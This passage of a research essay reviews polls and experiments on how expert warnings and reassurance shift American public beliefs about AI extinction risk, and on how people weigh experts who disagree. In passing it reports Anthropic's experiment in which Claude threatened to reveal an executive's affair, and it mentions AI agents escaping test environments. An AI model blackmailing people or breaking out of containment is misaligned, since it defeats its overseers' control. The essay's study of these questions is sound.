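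Responses to Quinnipiac's question show no jump either. The share of respondents expecting more harm than good from AI had grown by about a point a month in the year to March. At that pace it would have reached 61% by September, but it was 53%.

This doesn't mean that the warnings failed. Coxon and Hubinger warned that AI might kill everyone later, and neither question was about that. A listener could raise her estimate of extinction from 1% to 20% and still think that AI does more good than harm in her daily life because it helps with her emails. Quinnipiac compared its answers about daily life with those from March but gave no such comparison for human survival, the subject on which the warnings were most likely to change people's minds.

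Even a large change in public opinion would have been hard to attribute to the warnings. By September Americans had also learned of the Hugging Face hack, data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns, and the president was telling people not to worry. Pollsters had no comparable group of Americans who had missed the warnings but seen everything else. They also questioned a new sample each time, so nobody knows which individuals changed their minds. The warnings could have raised concern while the reassurance lowered it, leaving the polls almost unchanged.

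Concern about AI seems to have divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These figures don't establish that Trump's reassurance kept conservatives calm, because the 2023 and latest figures are three years apart and conservatives may have had other reasons, such as wanting to stay ahead of China. The size of the split also depends on the question. Politico found a smaller one, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

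Concern about extinction fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in a late-2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, and YouGov found it rising again during 2025. AI was much more capable at the end of 2024 than in early 2023, so the public wasn't simply responding to what the systems could do. News coverage may explain more of the change. In Pew's series, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI made its biggest jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, from 38% to 52%. In those months many people used ChatGPT for the first time and also heard leading scientists warn of extinction, so the effect of the warnings can't be separated from that of the technology, as is also true of the autumn of 2026.

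The British public may have reacted in much the same way. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings. There is less evidence for most other countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reviews mainly British and American polls and cautions against generalising from them.

### Worried people who carry on

Concern has done little to stop people using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Concern also hasn't made AI a leading issue for most voters. Nearly all of the 27% of Jain's respondents who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. Either they feel helpless about it or they didn't mean much by "likely". A belief held that loosely is probably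 easy to change in either direction, and changing it might have little effect on what people do.

Most Americans also distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them and 29% answered "not so much", while 24% had some or a lot. Yet in Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These results are compatible, since someone can think an executive is sincere and still not trust him with the technology. They suggest that a company which says its AI is safe will persuade few people, but neither poll asked about university scientists such as Melanie Mitchell, who offer reassurance but don't run AI companies.

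### Lay and expert estimates

Comparing the public with experts requires numerical estimates, which few polls collect. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that the median American put the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 at around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. AI researchers surveyed the same year gave a median of 5%, about a third of the public's median, even though their question also counted a severe and permanent loss of human power, which should have raised their estimates.

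That is the best evidence that the public is too afraid, but it is weak. It is three years old, and the median doesn't show how widely people's answers varied. Answers to this kind of question can also change enormously with the format, as the experiment on college graduates showed. Experts disagree just as widely. The sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 ended at 0.12% and the worried group at 20%, so 15% is within the range of informed opinion, towards its upper end. Expert surveys since then have asked mostly about other things. More than three-quarters of Field's respondents wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that figure isn't comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, which measures voters' own fears.

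Knowing more about AI doesn't obviously make people calmer. In a late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, so this may only mean that worried people read more about AI, or think they do. In an early 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

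Comparing the public's beliefs with those of experts measures agreement, not accuracy, and nobody can check whether forecasts of extinction are well calibrated. Forecasts of ordinary events can be checked, but none of these polls asked people for a dated forecast that has since come true or failed. So there is no record of public forecasts to compare with the experts' forecasts of Olympiad medals and test scores.

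Many people think extinction is almost certain and many others give it a 1% chance, so at least one of these groups must be far from the truth. Suppose three people give 1%, 15% and 95%, and an expert persuades each of them to halve their figure. If the best estimate is 5%, the person at 15% moves closer to it, to 7.5%. If the best estimate is 20%, that person moves further away. In both cases, the person at 95% becomes more accurate and the person at 1% becomes less accurate. An expert who wants to make the public more accurate therefore needs to know what the audience already believes as well as how big the risk is, and a television audience includes people with all three views.

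### Not yet a threat

Many people who aren't worried reached that view with reasons much like the experts'. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed, and then why. About 31% disagreed, and their explanations cover nearly the whole range of reassuring messages:

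| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 22% |
| People will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The statement ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invited the first answer. People who give a reason for an opinion may also be making it up afterwards. "Not yet" is the most interesting answer because it is the shortest form of the argument from present limits. Many who gave it seemed to think it settled the matter, and did not add that AI would stay harmless or that there would be time to react. About 7% of everyone surveyed gave this answer, so few people offered the argument unprompted.

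More people may hold the assumption behind it, that AI will stay much as it is. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 Americans how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks, and how it will compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% said AI was already better than professionals, and 37% said it would be in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. For translation, the share fell slightly, from 47% to 45%, and no task gained more than nine points. About a fifth of respondents were unsure, and some may expect AI to improve a great deal but still fall short of professionals. On the whole, though, respondents expected AI in 2036 to be much like today's, which is unlikely given its record on tests of ability since 2021.

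In a Yahoo poll reported by Android Central, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 53% thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity, so at least 14% must have thought both likely. These beliefs are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could help kill people without being smarter than they are. The poll does suggest that the public can think extinction more likely than most AI researchers do and still expect less than they do of what AI will soon be able to do. A talk about everything AI still gets wrong might bring the public's estimate of extinction closer to the researchers', but it would do so by reinforcing the public's low expectations of AI's abilities, which are more likely to be mistaken than its estimate of extinction.

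## How far expert talks and articles move beliefs about AI risk

A talk about AI's mistakes might lower people's estimates of extinction risk, but hardly anyone has tested this. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of warnings. The closest thing to a public test of reassurance was a debate in Toronto in June 2023, in which LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark that the risk is overstated.

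### Three points in Toronto

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. LeCun and Mitchell won because victory goes to the side that gains votes, but early accounts differed on how many they had gained. The video of the event ended with a closing vote of 61% to 39%, a swing of six points. A week later, the technology blog Global Nerdy reported a swing of four points. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a swing of three points, which means 64% still saw a threat.

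The accounts probably differ because the voting system broke down at the end of the evening and the organisers had to ask for closing votes by email. Nobody has published how many people replied. A three-point swing could therefore have appeared without anyone changing their mind. If 50% of those who saw a threat and 57% of the sceptics answered the email, the sceptics' share would rise from 33% to 36%. The same swing could appear if 9% of each side changed their vote for no particular reason, because the larger side would lose six points and gain only three.

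A vote can swing only slightly even when many people change their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Munk Debates (2023) repeated a news report that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds, but three percentage points was the net change. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched sides.

The vote was also a crude measure of belief. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 40% to 5% could reasonably agree both times that AI "poses an existential threat". The audience heard warnings and reassurance in equal measure, so the swing shows only how much more persuasive one side was than the other. LeCun and Mitchell might have changed many more people's minds if they had spoken unopposed, as experts often do in interviews and articles.

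### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens to cause human extinction, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

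About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares report that the respondents' mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range on a survey that offered seven. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

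| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers seem to have been the easiest to move, as Sandman would expect. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and listeners shaken by the arguments might have decided that they had known very little. The fall among experts comes from two people, who each moved down by roughly one range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the objections, but two people could easily have moved for other reasons.

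Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up. That split is 3,734 times as likely if each person had an 83% chance of going up as if each was equally likely to go either way. But this doesn't show that the arguments caused the rise, because no comparison group spent the hour listening to something else. Some people may have wanted to give the answer the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. The respondents had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer before the talk was ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Soares co-wrote the paper that measures his own persuasiveness, so it would be useful for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the survey.

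If reassuring talks work the same way, they will mostly change the beliefs of people who have heard little about the subject. A television audience probably includes many more such people than a Harvard lecture hall.

### Five headlines and the distraction claim

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read good news about AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so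 that they would differ in content but not in tone.

People who had read the extinction headlines then rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31. That last figure is less certain. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few would seem to hold by chance, and the 0.31 difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this.

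The question also mixed capability with likelihood, asking how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. A reader can come to think that AI could kill everyone without thinking it any more likely that it will. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that the question combined several judgements, and they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

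Their evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms is clearer. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" about present harms and future risks.

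This result answers the critics' claim about individual readers, at least for the few minutes after reading. Extinction warnings could still crowd out present harms in parliamentary committees and newspapers, which have limited time and space and must choose between subjects even if a person can worry about both. Experiments on individual readers can't detect that effect.

The group that read only good news comes closest to testing reassurance. Hoes and Gilardi plot its ratings of existential risk but don't state how far they differed from the control group's, though this could be calculated from their public data. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about reassuring talk, because reading about AI's benefits isn't the same as being told that the risk is small. Someone who reads that AI will soon cure cancer might conclude that it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

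### Eight pages of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), at New York University and Boston University, used much longer texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they tested whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were a person. Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. The study included 815 people after dropping those who failed a reading test.

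Of these, 97 read warnings, which were extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The others read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Netflix and Amazon. The table shows the average change on each five-point scale. Each neutral text had two versions, so its column gives two figures.

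| Agreement that | After warnings | After texts on language models | After texts on recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
| Testing makes AI safer | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

The warnings clearly made people think worse of AI and trust safety tests less. Comparison with the other groups suggests that they also increased fear of losing control, even though their readers' scores on that fell slightly. The scores fell because Hou and colleagues had changed the questions. Beforehand they asked about mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards about stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Every group agreed less with the stronger statements, but the scores of people who had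 read warnings fell about 0.2 points less than those of people who had read about language models, and about 0.6 less than those of people who had read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues called the result inconclusive because they tested the change against zero rather than against the changes in the other groups.

Readers of the neutral texts, which included an OpenAI press release and a company blog post, came to think slightly better of AI. The gains are too small to be sure of, but they are weak evidence that calm, factual writing about AI may reassure people a little without mentioning risk.

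Human-like wording made almost no difference. One version of a text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said this of "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 outcomes using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will teach as well as people.

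A popular way to reassure people is to tell them that AI is only software and that talk of thinking machines misleads them. Correcting the vocabulary seems to change little by itself, at least in one sitting. People spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, and years of hearing that AI "wants" things could have more effect than that.

### Arguments with objections attached

An informal series of online polls in 2024 came closer to testing the effect of what sceptics say. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read a short argument, and then estimated it again. In the first round, which had 40 people, each argument for worrying came with counterarguments below it. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments,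 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

So counterarguments may well lower estimates, even when they come right after the argument they answer. But the pollsters compared separate rounds without randomly assigning people to them, and 40 people is a small sample. The answers were also noisy. One person called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

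The argument from expert opinion, which suggested that experts put the risk at about 5%, was the least effective at raising estimates. People in these polls started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. A speaker who cites the 5% figure as a warning can therefore reassure most of the audience.

Other experiments have compared praise of AI with warnings. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence with a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% among those who saw no message, 59% after a sentence about AI making people safer, and 55% after one saying that it could end humanity. In May 2024, researchers gave 3,165 Americans mock news articles of about 400 words. The articles influenced opinion more, but the researchers asked about matters such as jobs, health care and regulation. Neither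 experiment shows whether praise of AI lowers people's estimates of the risk of extinction.

Some tests of warnings found much larger effects, apparently because of the questions they used. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had people look at material on catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, and 21% said "much more". At Harvard, where people answered the same question twice, only a third gave a higher estimate after an hour. Asking people whether their views have changed encourages them to say yes. People's concern may also be easier to raise than their probability estimates. In one before-and-after survey, an item from *The Economist* raised concern about extinction from AI by more than 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

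In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, and each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The ranking is useful to campaigners who want to know what mobilises people, but it only shows how the messages compare with one another. One theme has to come last even if every message works, and a warning that doesn't get anyone to sign a petition may still convince people that the danger is real.

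### Small effects that nobody followed up

To make the main results roughly comparable, the table divides each change by the width of its scale, which is 4 for answers from 1 to 5.

| Test | What people heard or read | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe: +0.25 to +0.28 out of 5 | 6–7% |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Chance of extinction or lasting loss of power: +6.4 points | 6% |
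| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | AI is good for society: −0.40 out of 5 | 10% |

An hour-long talk by Soares seems to have moved beliefs no more than five headlines did, though the comparison isn't fair. Most of the Harvard audience had already heard a good deal about the subject, and the newcomers' beliefs moved about twice as far as the average. The questions also differed, and a change in how capable people think AI is can't be converted into a change in probability.

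Reassurance may not lower estimates of the risk by as much as warnings raise them. People who think extinction has a 1% chance can't lower their estimate by six points, however persuasive the sceptic, while people who start at 50% can lower theirs a lot. A result from a Harvard audience that started at 50% would therefore be a bad guide to how a national audience would respond.

None of these researchers surveyed their participants again weeks later. Kestin and Soares asked again at the end of the event, and the online experiments measured beliefs within the same session. The Munk Debate accidentally measured opinion after people had gone home, but without a reliable record of who was answering. A change in belief would hardly matter to public policy if it faded within days, but it could matter a great deal if it lasted and people heard the same message every month.

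Of the three main tests, only the Harvard survey measured how sure people were of their risk estimates. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose by 0.3, and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. They may have, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. A reassuring talk could also make people more confident without changing their estimates. A listener who says 10% before and after the talk, but now feels certain of it, may take less notice when the next AI agent escapes from a test.

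### The missing trial

No researcher seems to have published a randomised trial in which some people hear a sceptical expert call extinction from AI very unlikely and others hear something else, and everyone then estimates the risk. Such a trial would be cheap and fairly easy to run. It would need at least five groups, each watching a talk of the same length:

| Group | Talk | What it would help to show |
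|---|---|---|
| Plain reassurance | A sceptic argues from AI's present failures that extinction is very unlikely | Whether reassurance lowers estimates, and by how much |
| Dated reassurance | The same sceptic limits the claim to 2030 and says what would change it | Whether naming a date stops people from relaxing about later decades |
| Warning | An expert argues that extinction is a serious possibility | Whether warnings move people more than reassurance does |
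| Both | Plain reassurance and a warning, each cut to half length, in random order | What people believe after hearing experts disagree |
| Unrelated | An expert explains something else | What happens to answers when nobody mentions AI risk |

Participants would estimate the chance of extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100, and say how confident they were. Separate questions would cover worry, policy and what people plan to do. Everyone would answer after the talk, but only half of each group should also answer before it, because answering beforehand may make people think harder about the talk or try to keep their answers consistent.

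The follow-up, about four weeks later, should open with a question that doesn't mention AI, to test whether the talk made AI come to mind less readily. A question about probability can't measure that. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed public awareness since December 2022, asks people to name three likely causes of extinction, much as Rethink Priorities did in Britain. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology".

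The trial would have to be large, because the effect is probably small. Suppose that people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, meaning that they are widely spread, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups. The usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

people in each group. If a quarter drop out before the follow-up, each group must start with about 1,450, which makes about 7,300 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that.

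Lower estimates alone wouldn't show that people had become more accurate, so the trial also needs forecasts that can be checked within months. People could give the chance that AI passes a particular test of scientific research by a set date, or that a company reports an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. Researchers could then compare the groups' Brier scores. They would need many questions and should repeat the trial in another year, because after six quiet months the reassured group would score well regardless of what the sceptic had said. They should also score forecasts of harm separately from forecasts of ability, since the same talk could improve one and worsen the other.

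## How people weigh experts who disagree

The public often hears a calm expert on AI beside an alarmed one, as the audience of the Munk Debate did. What a listener believes afterwards depends on how much weight she gives each expert and how much she keeps for her own earlier view:

$$p = w_0 p_0 + w_c p_c + w_a p_a$$

Here $p_0$ is her earlier estimate of the risk, $p_c$ and $p_a$ are the calm expert's and the alarmed expert's estimates, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose she starts at 5%, the calm expert says 0.1% and the alarmed one says 20%. If she gives her own view a weight of 0.4 and each expert 0.3, her estimate rises to about 8%, even though she weighs the two experts equally.

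Making a very low estimate even lower barely changes an average like this. She would still end at 8% if the calm expert had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, but she would end at 14% if the alarmed expert had said 40% instead of 20%. She might instead think in ratios, in which case 0.1% is a fiftieth of her own figure, while 20% is only four times as high. A geometric average of the odds, with the same weights, gives about 2.5%, so the same debate would have reassured her. Which method people use for AI risk is unknown.

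### Why alarm can outweigh calm

Viscusi et al. (1991) studied how people combine conflicting estimates of environmental risks. They told 646 adults about two studies that disagreed on the risk of a nerve disease or a cancer in a place they might move to. Using later survey data, Viscusi, Magat and Huber found in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999) that people gave disproportionate weight to the high estimate, whichever source it came from. The tendency was strongest when experts disagreed. Smokers did this less than nonsmokers, perhaps because they were used to living with a risk.

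One likely reason is trust. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, partly because people find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, found this pattern in three studies of health risks. People trusted research more when it indicated danger than when it indicated safety, however credible the source was, and their confidence grew with the size of the danger. They also had more confidence in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in tests that found it harmless.

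Giving warnings more weight than reassurances is partly sensible. Suppose an animal test catches 60% of harmful additives and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A finding of harm multiplies the odds that the additive is harmful by 12, while a finding of no harm only divides them by about 2.4. Marcus's remark that nobody has explained how AI could kill everyone resembles a finding of no harm, and people are right not to be fully reassured by it. But Coxon's warning was a forecast, not a finding of harm, so it doesn't deserve the extra trust that a positive test does.

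Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, found no alarmism on average among 608 students in economics classes. The students estimated how warm their region would be in 2011–2020, saw two forecasts that Cameron attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, and then estimated again. Their new estimates were roughly weighted averages of their original estimates and the two forecasts.

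Cameron's result is compatible with Viscusi's because Viscusi studied which of two estimates people favour, while Cameron used a different test. She would have called the students alarmist only if their weights on the two outside forecasts had added up to more than 1. A student who gave 0.6 to the higher forecast and 0.1 to the lower one would not have counted as alarmist, despite favouring the higher forecast.

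She also found that the further apart the two forecasts were, the more the students relied on their earlier views. If people do the same with AI, the listener who started at 5% might keep a weight of 0.8 for her own view and give each expert 0.1, ending at 6% instead of 8%. Open disagreement would then leave her original belief mostly unchanged, whether it came from a textbook or a film. Cameron pointed out that this could help people who want to spread confusion choose their targets.

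### Good news about oneself

Other research suggests that people accept good news more readily than bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw the average risk for people like them, and they later estimated again. They changed their estimates by about 7 points for every 10 points of error when the average was lower than their first estimate, but by only about 3 when it was higher. Fifteen of the 19 changed their estimates more after good news, although they remembered the bad news equally well.

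*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), by Shah and colleagues, attributes this pattern to a statistical artefact. One difficulty is deciding what counts as bad news, because a person's own risk can reasonably differ from the average. Suppose a woman who has never smoked thinks her chance of getting some disease is 10% and the average person's is 20%. She then learns that the average is 15%. Under the original experiment's method, this counts as bad news because 15% is higher than her own 10%. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so she should lower her estimate to about 7%. If she did, her sensible update would count as a failure to learn from bad news.

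Shah and colleagues found no sign of optimism in five experiments of their own, though they conceded that every available method had serious weaknesses. Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that mistakes in those experiments had hidden the bias. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a 2017 study of 27 people, then compared their answers with those a perfectly rational person would give using Bayes' theorem. By that standard, they should have changed their answers 0.9 points more after bad news than after good, but they changed them 1.1 points more after good news.

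In 2022 Burton and colleagues tested 300 people and reported in *Optimism where there is none* that people show a similar asymmetry for neutral events, where wishful thinking can't explain it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, then tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks and found no asymmetry. They also reanalysed Burton's data using four methods, three of which showed the asymmetry only in the first of four experiments.

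Much of this dispute is between two groups defending their earlier work. People probably favour good news about themselves under some conditions, but how strongly is uncertain.

### How both findings can hold

People seem to stop favouring good news when they are already frightened or sad. Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, ran a version of Sharot's task in France between 2019 and 2022. The 58 people tested before the pandemic or after the state of emergency favoured good news about their own futures. The 65 tested during the emergency did not, mainly because they responded less to good news. In *Negative Mood and Optimism Bias*, students favoured good news when they were in a neutral mood but not when the researchers had made them sad. A viewer who has just heard that AI could kill her children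 may therefore be less receptive to a reassuring expert who speaks next.

The kind of risk may also matter. Sharot asked people about their own lives, while Viscusi asked about hazards in the environment. Psychologists sometimes call the two outlooks "private optimism" and "public despair". In *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to news about public risks. They asked people about floods, water shortages and other effects of climate change, then showed them the scientific projections. In the first experiment, with 278 people, 60% responded more to bad news and 35% more to good. In the second, with 306, the split was 48% to 46%, which could easily be chance. Neither experiment found the preference for good news that Kube and colleagues had predicted.

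The private–public explanation doesn't fit those results well. People in the first experiment judged how likely they were to be affected themselves, while people in the second answered questions about the events in general. If people are optimistic about themselves and gloomy about the world, good news should have done better in the first experiment, but it did worse.

Another explanation is that people accept whatever supports their existing view. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, found that people who doubted human-caused climate change revised their beliefs when they heard that warming would be milder than expected, but not when they heard that it would be worse. Strong believers did the reverse. Kube and colleagues object that Sunstein's team tested only one belief and used invented figures. Yet Kube's team found a weak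 version of the same pattern, as participants who cared less about the environment gave slightly more weight to good news (correlations of −0.13 and −0.18). They recruited through email lists and social media, and about 70% of participants were women with an average age of around 30, so the sample may have contained a larger share of worried people than the country does.

If Sunstein's pattern holds for AI, a debate between Marcus and Coxon would make sceptical viewers calmer and worried viewers more worried. The audience would become more divided, though its average view might not change. Research on personal optimism also suggests that a viewer might accept reassurance about her own job more readily than reassurance about humanity. Both predictions are guesses based on studies of illness, crime and climate, and the second relies on a distinction that Kube's experiments did not clearly support.

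### One scientist on each side

Quoting one expert from each side can also mislead people about what other experts think. False balance means presenting two sides as equal when most experts hold one of them. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Compared with those who saw only the count, these participants distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts strongly agreed and questions that split them, even though they could see the count too. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

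Megan Imundo and David Rapp extended this research to climate change in 2022. People who read a climate scientist's argument alongside a denier's thought there was less agreement among scientists than did people who read only the scientist's argument. Telling readers where the weight of the evidence lay reduced this effect. Editors who include a dissenter can therefore reduce the harm by saying how unusual the dissenter's view is.

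More recently, in *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), Logemann and colleagues tested whether misinformation shown without a scientist beside it makes people think that climate scientists are divided. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports that it did. People who saw less agreement among scientists tended, in turn, to believe less in human-caused climate change and to support action less.

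### Telling people how many experts agree

The obvious remedy for false balance is to tell people how many scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,527 people. A third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read both that and that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. The rest read a message that mentioned neither figure. Beforehand, participants estimated the first figure at 85% on average.

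The table compares people who read only the 97% message with a comparison group that read neither. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The last column uses *d* to estimate the share of the comparison group that would fall below the average reader of the message if answers followed a bell curve, so 50% means no effect.

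| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | Share exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| How many scientists they think agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people are causing climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message changed people's beliefs about what scientists think much more than it changed their own views. Support for public action hardly changed, and Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on it. Their samples were unlike the general public, since 68% of the participants had a university degree.

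Supporters of consensus messages expect them to affect policy indirectly. In their "gateway belief model", people first learn that scientists agree, then become a little more convinced and worried, and then support action more. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports a test on 6,301 Americans whose results fitted that sequence. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page also lists a large replication in China from 2025. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools earlier experiments and, according to its subtitle, highlighting the consensus "increases support for public action on climate change".

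The results can be reconciled if the indirect effect is real but tiny. A message that shifts belief and worry by a tenth of a standard deviation or less can't be expected to shift support much through them, and even 10,527 people may be too few to detect the effect. The last step of the model is the least secure, because the experimenters changed what people knew about scientists but didn't separately change how worried they were. Something else could therefore explain why worried people support action. Sander van der Linden, who helped develop the model, co-wrote the 27-country test and both replications, so an independent test would be valuable.

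Consensus messages don't seem to polarize people as the forecasts in Sunstein's study did. Većkalov and colleagues found that people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their view of the consensus slightly more than others, because they had started further from the truth. People may accept that scientists hold an opinion more easily than they adopt it themselves.

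The 88% figure added nothing to worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people may already have known roughly what it was, since they had guessed 84% on average. They also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, because even a little visible dissent can weaken a message about agreement. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers told some people that 97% of climate scientists agree and others that only 63% do. Beliefs shifted with the agreement people perceived. A low figure can therefore leave people less convinced than they would have been without one.

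### Messages of hope

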